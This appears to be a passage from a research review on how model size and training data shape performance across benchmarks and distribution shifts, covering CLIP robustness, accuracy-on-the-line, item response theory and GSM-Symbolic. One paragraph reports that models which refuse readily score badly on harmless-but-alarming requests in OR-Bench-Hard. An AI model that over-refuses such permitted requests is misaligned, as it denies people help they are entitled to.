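The first two models are equally good on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu does much better on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest loss on general text but the highest on HellaSwag and PIQA. Replacing Llama with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, changes the MMLU losses by no more than 0.3.

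### Predictable scores that stay apart

Scores on two tests can be predictable from one another without becoming equal. As an invented example, let the floors be 0.50 for x and 0.80 for y, with K = 1.2 and κ = 1. As the model grows, its avoidable loss on x goes to zero:

| Avoidable loss on x | Loss on x | Loss on y | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.52 | 0.42 | 1.38 |
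| 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.60 |

Anyone who knows the curve can calculate the loss on y from the loss on x at every size. Because K and κ are positive, models trained on the same text also rank in the same order on both. But the difference between the two losses shrinks only to 0.30, the difference between their floors, and their ratio grows.

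When a model's loss is higher on one collection of text than on another, part of the difference may be unavoidable because the text is harder, and the rest comes from the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on six collections, and tested each model on the other collections too. The estimated loss floor for a collection the model had not trained on could be well above the loss achieved by training on that collection directly. This was true even of SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, which are broadly similar mixtures. If the estimates are right, adding parameters cannot remove this excess loss, but adding suitable text to the training data can.

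The curve relating loss on English web text to loss on computer code also bends, with each further reduction in English loss bringing a smaller reduction in code loss. This corresponds to a κ above 1. On multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1, so later improvements in training loss brought larger gains. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the material for such tests may lie in a tail of the training text that only larger or longer-trained models learn. Huang and colleagues later found something similar when they mixed rare tasks into ordinary text.

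The power law that Held and colleagues fitted to the ratio of two losses is this formula with both floors set to zero. κ is then the comparison test's rate of improvement divided by the baseline's, about 1.5 for humanities against science subjects on Nemotron-CC. With nonzero floors, the two losses can level off at any distance from each other, which avoids the implausible prediction that humanities would keep improving faster than science subjects.

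The narrowing gaps between subjects in that study are compatible with a single curve, since the gap can vary along it. The varieties of English are harder to fit onto one curve, because their gaps shifted with added parameters but not with added text. But those shifts were mostly below 1% of the loss per tenfold increase in compute, and *LLMs on the Line* could easily have missed an effect that small.

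### How far the rule extends

To test the effect of size, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama and Mamba models with 59 million to 420 million parameters. The largest used about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, a fifth of the largest budget in Held and colleagues' study. They included public models with up to 20 billion parameters only in their other comparisons. They think it unlikely that larger models would behave differently, but a sevenfold range of small models is weak evidence for that. Brandfonbrener and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, because their curves predicted the losses of six models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of any model used to fit the curves.

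In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw conclusions from small models by assuming that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. They call this regularity the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They also trained models with many randomly chosen training settings. Only 7.9% of the settings brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to underrate small models and overestimate the effect of size. Loss-to-loss curves are less exposed to this error, because in *LLMs on the Line* changes in the learning rate and similar settings did not shift the curves.

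Two models with the same loss may have the same test score, but that score can still be hard to predict at a lower loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with training loss and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Results on a single test can also change abruptly. When Llama models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, increasing the size from 365 million to 417 million parameters lowered the loss on that text by only 0.08, while the loss on MMLU fell from 3.52 to 2.24. In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that larger models consistently reached lower training loss, but that in some settings this loss failed to predict results on downstream tasks.

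The rule also depends on what the models learn to predict. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained more than 120 models, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on a collection of 2.3 million heart recordings. Some models learned to predict diagnoses, and others learned from the recordings without labels. The researchers then fitted a simple final layer for each new dataset. On clinical tasks not used in training, κ was up to 7.6 times as high for the models that learned without labels as for those that learned to predict diagnoses. The recordings were the same, so the training method changed the curve. The generative image classifiers in the previous section are another example, whereas all the models in *LLMs on the Line* learned to predict the next token.

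(The electrocardiogram paper describes a κ above 1 as accelerating returns, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe it as diminishing returns. Both descriptions are correct. If K is 1 and κ is 2, halving the avoidable loss on x from 1 to 0.5 lowers the avoidable loss on y from 1 to 0.25, and halving it again lowers that to 0.06. The loss on y falls faster in proportion, but each unit of improvement on x brings less improvement on y than the one before.)

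### The source of CLIP's robustness

The same confusion between size and data arose earlier with image models. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images and classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Earlier models were mostly trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled images of 1,000 kinds of object, and did much worse on images from elsewhere. On ImageNetV2, a later test set built by nearly the same procedure as the original, most of these models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost 6. For a model with 75% accuracy on the original test, a 12-point loss multiplies the error rate by about 1.5, and a 6-point loss multiplies it by about 1.2.

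CLIP differed from its predecessors in many ways. It had over 300 times as many training images, from a different mix of sources, and it learned from language instead of fixed labels. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which difference explained its robustness. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

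One experiment tested the role of language by training two models on the same 463,622 ImageNet images. One model was trained with the images' original titles, descriptions and tags, recovered from Flickr, and the other with ordinary labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP. Starting from the language component of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

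Another experiment removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that had produced robust models. A model that learned first from the images alone, then from labels found by searching the captions for object names, scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on tests with shifted distributions. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

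Other experiments ruled out the wording of the descriptions and the type of training objective as explanations for CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images based on earlier work, in which training on random subsets of a collection changed accuracy but not effective robustness. CLIP's creators had already found that the model's size and architecture did not affect its robustness. The remaining explanation was the mix of training images.

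*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that all these experiments used fairly weak models, and the causes of robustness could differ at higher accuracy. Fang and colleagues also did not establish which property of CLIP's training images helped. The model might have learned from varied photographs to recognise objects in any style, or the collection might have contained many images like those in the unusual tests.

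### Training without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) tested these two explanations with renditions, which are drawings, paintings, clip art and similar images. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 11 million other renditions had remained in that data.

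The researchers started from LAION-200M, about 200 million captioned web images left after removing near-duplicates from a larger collection. An annotator sorted 19,000 of these by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether fine surface texture was visible. The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and checked them on the rest. They set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the images the classifiers accepted were correctly labelled. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Most of the remaining images could not be classified confidently enough to use. The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way because ImageNet-R, a standard test of renditions, contained some ordinary photographs.

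They then trained CLIP models of the same size from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% | 1.36 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | 0.97 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% | 0.96 |

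Leaving renditions out of training cut accuracy on them by more than half, with no loss on natural images. The first two rows show the same effect in a cleaner comparison, because the random sample also contained many ambiguous images. The model trained only on natural images still recognised far more renditions than guessing would have, so some knowledge transferred.

Training on more natural images did not close the accuracy gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample of the same size on most rendition tests. The researchers expect this ratio to hold for larger sets. However, the experiment varied only the number of images, so it does not rule out that a much larger model would learn more about drawings from photographs.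 The researchers also did not balance the kinds of object in the two collections, so some of the gap could come from objects that appear more often in drawings.

Natural images still helped when combined with renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

### Adding styles and objects back

Varied training data can help even if none of it is in the style of the test. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which styles and objects a model trained on. They began with mostly natural images and added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraws" (very rough line drawings). They kept the type of model fixed and the total number of images similar. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of objects.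 Except in the last row, the model had not trained on sketches of those objects.

| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside that list | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

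Training on other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first and last rows, and adding sketches of unrelated objects raised this to about 70%. This is transfer, since the model had never trained on a sketch of any of the tested objects. Training on sketches of those objects still worked better.

The third row shows that more coverage can also lower accuracy. Suppose the training data contain sketches of cats but not of dogs, and both are possible answers. A model can then learn that a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen sketched, and call a sketched dog a cat. Kempf and colleagues tested this by replacing the sketches of possible answers with sketches of other objects, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. When they added styles one at a time, some raised accuracy a lot, while others barely changed it or slightly lowered it.

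Transfer failed almost completely for quickdraws. A model trained on all the other styles and on quickdraws of some objects recognised 50.7% of quickdraws of those objects but only 1.7% of quickdraws of other objects. Removing captions that named the style did not help. Inside the network, quickdraws shared fewer active units with other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that transfer needs shared internal features. The measurements fit this conclusion, but the researchers did not show that creating such features would repair the failure.

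The training sets had about 500,000 to 10 million images. The results were consistent across three base collections, but the experiment did not test whether a larger model would need fewer styles.

### Does size bring variety with it?

One reply is that the distinction matters little in practice. If larger models always come with more varied training data, users get more even performance whether size or data causes it.

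Strict classifiers identify 0.4% of ImageNet's training set as renditions, such as drawings, which is about 5,000 images. For LAION-200M, the figure is 7.9%, or 16 million images. LAION-200M is about 156 times as large as ImageNet and its share of renditions is about 20 times as high, so it has about 3,000 times as many. This increase didn't require anyone to collect drawings deliberately. Even if the mix stays the same, a collection ten times as large has ten times as many examples of every rare kind. Huang and colleagues showed that a larger model can also learn from rare examples that a smaller one fails to retain. Model size and data therefore reinforce each other, and an experiment that holds one of them fixed will understate what developers gain by increasing both.

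But the link depends on how developers collect and filter the data. A developer who replaces C4 with a larger collection filtered for educational value could improve a model's MMLU score while making it worse at PIQA. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six public sources of captioned images for training CLIP, and none was best on all the shifted tests. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, that work also found that training on a mix of sources produces a level of robustness between those of the individual sources. Adding a second source can therefore make a model less robust on a test for which the first source was better.

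The reply fails for material that the web hardly contains. If one web image in 10 million shows a certain industrial fault, a collection of 200 million images has about 20 examples and one of 2 billion has about 200. If the only pictures of the fault are in a manufacturer's private files, both collections have none. A larger model can then do better only through transfer from other material. The quickdraw results show that such transfer can be close to zero, even when a model has trained on other examples in the same style.

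Electrocardiograms are a real example of data that come from hospitals rather than web crawls. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model with 3.8 million parameters matched or outperformed pretrained models more than 20 times its size. Its conclusion was that neither larger models nor larger datasets consistently improved transfer to new clinical tasks. Li and colleagues respond that such comparisons changed the architecture and training method along with the size, which can hide a benefit of size just as varied data can exaggerate one. In their own, better controlled experiments, the gain on other hospitals' datasets from adding parameters or recordings depended strongly on architecture and training method.

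## Comparisons across many existing models

The experiments so far changed one thing at a time, mostly in small models. Researchers have also run hundreds of finished models on the same tests and checked whether scores on different tests rise together and rank the models similarly. These comparisons cover a far wider range of systems, but they can't isolate the effect of size because finished models also differ in data and training method.

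### Accuracy on a line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Many conditions altered existing images, for example by blurring them. Seven used unaltered photographs or video frames. These seven included ImageNetV2 (the repeat of the original test set) and ObjectNet (which shows objects in varied scenes).

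Among models with ordinary ImageNet training, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00) and also predicted accuracy on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Yet all of these models scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, although people do about equally well on both.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, including classifying satellite images and wildlife-camera photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on four others with an R² above 0.99. Enlarging a model, or training it for longer or on more of the same data, moved it along the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, fell on the line.

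The lines are straightest after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. One such transformation is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds on a shifted test are always half the odds on the standard test, which gives a straight line with a slope of 1:

| Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
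|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points | 1.33 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 points | 1.67 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points | 1.82 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 point | 1.98 |

Because the line rises, models on it rank in the same order on both tests, but a model's two scores are equal only at 0% and 100%. As accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, the absolute gap between the two scores shrinks towards zero and the relative gap grows towards 2.

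The slope need not be 1. Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case with two classes, whose inputs scatter around opposite centres. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to the one a linear classifier relies on, so the move barely affects accuracy. Plotting shifted accuracy against standard accuracy on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit, gives a line with slope α/γ. If the centres move 30% closer together and the scatter stays the same, the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 90% standard accuracy then gets 81.5% on the shifted test, and one with 99% gets 94.8%. The absolute gap falls from 8.5 to 4.2 points, but the ratio of shifted to standard error rises from about 1.9 to 5.2, and it grows without limit as standard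 accuracy approaches 100%.

A near-perfect fit is also stronger evidence about the ranking of models with very different accuracies than about the ranking of models with similar ones. The ImageNet comparison included AlexNet, from 2012, and much more accurate successors. Across such a wide range, r² barely changes if a few models within a percentage point of each other switch ranks between tests.

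### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness, the measure in the CLIP experiments, to separate robustness from a general rise in accuracy. Its formula is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts.

They compare a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one with a model that scores 90% and 76%. If the line is the one in the table, ordinary models with those standard scores would get 66.7% and 81.8% on the shifted test, so the first model's effective robustness is about +8 points and the second's is about −6. The second model is still more accurate on both tests, so effective robustness alone is not a reason to choose a model. For example, networks trained to resist deliberately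 misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst result from neighbouring video frames. But those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without the special training.

A larger model that stays on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however high its scores. Of the methods in the 2020 comparison, only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. The best such model on ImageNetV2 lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another network, trained on about 300 times the usual number of images, was slightly below the line. The mix of training data seems to explain such differences better than the amount, as the later CLIP experiments showed.

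### Shifts without a reliable line

On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, a model's accuracy on the hospitals seen in training is a poor predictor of its accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs for each model did not remove the variation.

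Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. This fits the researchers' theory that the relationship is linear if the shift rescales the existing variation, but can break down if the shift adds variation in new directions.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant input features can make standard and shifted accuracy negatively correlated, so models that score higher on the standard test tend to score lower on the shifted one.

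ImageNet-A shows that the way test images are selected can make the relationship between accuracy on two tests nonlinear. It contains new photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, models less accurate than ResNet-50 got almost none of these images right. Above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so later models quickly closed the gap between their accuracy on the two tests. On ImageNetV2, where the initial gap was much smaller, progress was slow. How fast a gap closes as models improve therefore depends partly on which model's mistakes were used to select the images.

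### From one shifted test to another

Among the ImageNet models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions only weakly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' generalisation to one dataset predicts their generalisation to another. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on seven other datasets for the same task.

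The table gives some of the accuracies after training on SNLI. MNLI covers more kinds of text than SNLI, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 94.2% | 78.6% | 50.6% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1% | 86.0% | 49.7% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 69.6% |
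| SmolLM, 3 billion | 97.3% | 90.5% | 76.3% |

Making OPT eleven times as large reduced the accuracy gap between SNLI and MNLI from 15.6 to 10.1 points, but accuracy on PAWS stayed at chance. Anyone who tested only MNLI would have concluded that size was closing the gap. SmolLM, a much newer model with a tenth of the parameters, did better than the larger OPT model on all three tests.

Larger models in a family mostly do better on several of these tests at once, which makes the tests look more alike than they are. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, they used accuracy on the training dataset to predict accuracy on every shifted test, then subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy. This difference is again effective robustness, here with the curve fitted to one model's checkpoints. They then correlated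 these differences between pairs of tests.

The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. For OLMo 2 models trained on MNLI, the correlation between RTE and ANLI was −0.40 with 7 billion parameters, −0.95 with 13 billion and +0.62 with 32 billion. Correlations didn't strengthen with size in general, though SmolLM's were more consistently positive than those of an OPT model of similar size. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so large correlations can arise by chance, and I wouldn't read much into any single value. The method also compares checkpoints from one model's training, so it can't establish whether different models rank the same way across tests. The results do show that an unexpectedly good score on one shifted test is weak evidence that a model will do unexpectedly well on another.

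### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Two models of equal size can differ on a benchmark because one was trained on that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect in 56 base models (models without later training as assistants) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began reporting that they added instructions and question-and-answer material to the main training data.

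At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. This raised the older models' scores a lot but the newer models' scores only a little, which reduced the gap to about half a point on each benchmark. The remaining gap was not statistically significant.

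Fine-tuning could in principle hide a real difference in ability, so the researchers also tried to create the lead artificially. They trained one copy of each sufficiently large older model on task data and left another copy unchanged. The trained copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the newer models. After the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the lead was again about half a point.

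The newer models' lead also depended on the question format. The usual method for HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead under that method. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests. Memorised test questions would not explain the difference between the two methods, since the questions were the same in both.

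Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 versions, and compared the model rankings before and after fine-tuning. They measured how well two benchmarks' rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

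| | Models as delivered | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties | 76% | 88% |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation explained by one component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The last row refers to the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The share of variation it captures rose from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone, and increased with training compute across model families.

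A base model's loss on ordinary text before any fine-tuning predicted its rank afterwards quite well, with an average τ of 0.78, which is evidence against the idea that the fine-tuning itself made the models alike. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51. The researchers left out six benchmarks that gave odd results during fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. This may also have raised the agreement between benchmarks, since those six might have agreed less with the rest.

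### Potential and performance as delivered

Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after preparation for the task. This is the right quantity for a firm that will fine-tune a model on its own examples. It is less useful to someone who asks a finished chatbot for medical advice, because that person gets a model with only whatever preparation the developer provided.

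After fine-tuning, each of a model's 24 scores comes from a different version of it, trained on questions from the same source as the test. That removes much of the mismatch between training and testing that made the scores inconsistent. The result therefore shows that models that learn one task well from examples usually learn others well, and that larger models tend to be better at this, but it doesn't show that a single large model performs equally well on tests it wasn't fine-tuned for.

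The method has practical limits too. Many recent benchmarks come without training questions, some companies don't readily allow customers to fine-tune their models, and the largest model in the comparison had 14 billion parameters.

### Questions that do not respond to scale

An average score can rise with model size while many questions stay exactly as hard as before. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models that answer questions about images, with 1 to 72 billion parameters in their language component. They varied both model size and image size, and followed each question through every combination within a series of models. They then sorted the results by average accuracy:

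| Average accuracy on the question | Share of cases | Change in probability of the right answer, lowest to highest quarter of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 20.0% | Not reported |
| 20% to 90% | 49.4% | +0.239 |
| Below 20% | 30.7% | +0.014 |

Nearly all the measured improvement therefore comes from the middle group, so the apparent benefit of scale depends on the share of middle questions in the test. Suppose test A has 80% middle questions and 20% hard ones, and test B has 20% middle and 80% hard. Going from the lowest to the highest quarter of compute raises the average probability of a right answer by about 19 percentage points on A and 6 on B. Test A was easier to begin with, so the absolute gap between the tests widens by 13 points.

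Results differed by type of question. Among reasoning questions, 42.2% of cases were in the bottom group, compared with 26.5% for questions about seeing details. The researchers also estimated that, with unlimited model size and image detail, the error would still be 78% for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite photographs, but mostly close to zero for reading text.

These are extrapolations from open models of at most 72 billion parameters, and better models may well answer many of the hard questions. The sorting rule can also put a question in the bottom group even though it responds to scale. In the series with six model sizes, if only the largest model answers a question correctly, and does so at every image size, the average accuracy is 17%, which is low enough for the bottom group. But such cases can't be typical, or the average change would have been larger. In the bottom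 group, the probability of a right answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1% of cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8%.

### One ability for all questions

Item response theory, one of the alternatives to average scores that Jo and Wilson describe, can compare models that answered different questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

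1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The odds of a correct answer are then exp(θ − b). If two models attempt the same question, the ratio of their odds is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), which does not depend on b. Easy and hard questions therefore give the same estimate of the gap between the models.

This works only if one ability accounts for every systematic difference between the models. Once that ability is known, a mistake on one question must also not help predict mistakes on others. Comparing models that were given different tests also requires estimates of question difficulty on a common scale, made using models for which the same kinds of questions are hard.

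Even then, only the ability estimate is independent of the questions. Suppose every question on one test has difficulty −2 and every question on another has difficulty 2. A model with θ = 0 scores 88% on the first test and 12% on the second, and a model with θ = 4 scores 99.8% and 88%. As θ rises from 0 to 4, the gap between the two scores falls from 76 points to 12, but the ratio of error rates between the tests rises from about 7 to 48. This ratio approaches e⁴, or about 55, as θ increases further.

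The straight lines for image models fit this theory. If the questions within each test are equally difficult, the formula implies that a model's log odds on one test equal its log odds on the other plus a constant. The halved odds in the earlier example correspond to a shifted test that is harder by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply a question separates strong from weak models, and this can change the line's slope. The Camelyon17 results can't fit any version that gives each model a single ability, because models with the same score on one set of hospitals had very different scores on another.

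In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on 6,612 checkpoints of language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Estimated ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ability estimated from the easier half of a benchmark predicted scores on the harder half well, and results on ARC's easier questions also predicted results on its harder ones well. The researchers limit the claim to tests that measure the same thing. The method also needs earlier models' answers to the harder questions to establish their difficulty, so it can't forecast scores on a new test. With 50 questions per benchmark, it found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande, which the researchers attribute to questions too alike to separate the models.

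### The general factor and model size

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations between many scores with a few hidden quantities, called factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 language models and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, earlier studies disagreed on the number of factors, as Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three and Ilić (2023) found one.

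Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve relating the index to expected score, so the same gap between two models on the index can correspond to a large score difference on one benchmark and almost none on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a second, much smaller component of borderline significance, which separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

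A general factor may reflect something other than ability, such as model size. If two tests each correlate 0.82 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate about 0.67 with each other. Epoch AI similarly points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation even between benchmarks that rank current models differently. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns included size as a separate variable, that factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on new tests better than methods based on scaling laws did.

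*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to separate a general factor, which the benchmarks have in common, from factors specific to each benchmark. In these models, size improved the general factor much more than the specific ones. Ten times as many parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.52. The factors specific to the other five benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.13.

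The same analysis gives reasons for caution about using a single scale. In the raw scores, the effect of model size varied between benchmarks, contributors and types of model by about as much as its average value, with benchmarks the largest source of variation. Some questions remained correlated after the researchers removed the general and specific factors, which violates an assumption of item response theory. Models ranked in broadly the same order on the general factor as on the leaderboard, but only one model was in the top 1% of both.

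Safety tests fit a single scale less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three was how readily a model refuses requests. Models that refuse readily do well on benchmarks of harmful requests and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, so which of two models ranks as safer can depend on the mix of questions.

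## Tests that alter the question and keep the skill

A model may score lower on one benchmark than on another because the first covers harder subjects. Researchers can rule this out by pairing every question with an altered version that poses the same problem with different names, numbers, wording or layout. Each problem then has the same weight in both tests, so the gap in error between them is the average, over problems, of the error on the altered version minus the error on the original. A different mix of subjects can't explain that gap.

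Pairing also makes the gap easier to measure. Suppose a model answers about 80% of 100 questions correctly. If the second test has 100 unrelated questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If it has altered versions of the first 100, and only ten answers change between right and wrong, the standard error is about 3.2 points. But the score can stay the same even when answers change, for example if five right answers become wrong and five wrong ones become right.

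### A hundred word problems in fifty versions

The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, whose grade-school word problems need only the four basic arithmetic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 randomly chosen GSM8K test questions into templates. Each template has blanks for the names and numbers, plus conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, then ran 25 models on these tests with eight worked examples in the prompt.

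Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals. The paper's summary says that all of them did, but its full results show that o1-mini and two versions of Llama 3 8B scored higher. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

The researchers also made versions that change more. One set adds two clauses to each problem. For example, a question about the price of a phone call gains a third price band and a discount on large bills. Another set adds an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added remark is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

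The table gives the accuracy of six of the models, all of them instruction-tuned.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 46.0% | 40.1% | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
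| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead reproduced solution steps from their training data. They argued that someone who understands a problem solves it regardless of the characters' names. They also suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, which would have inflated scores on those questions.

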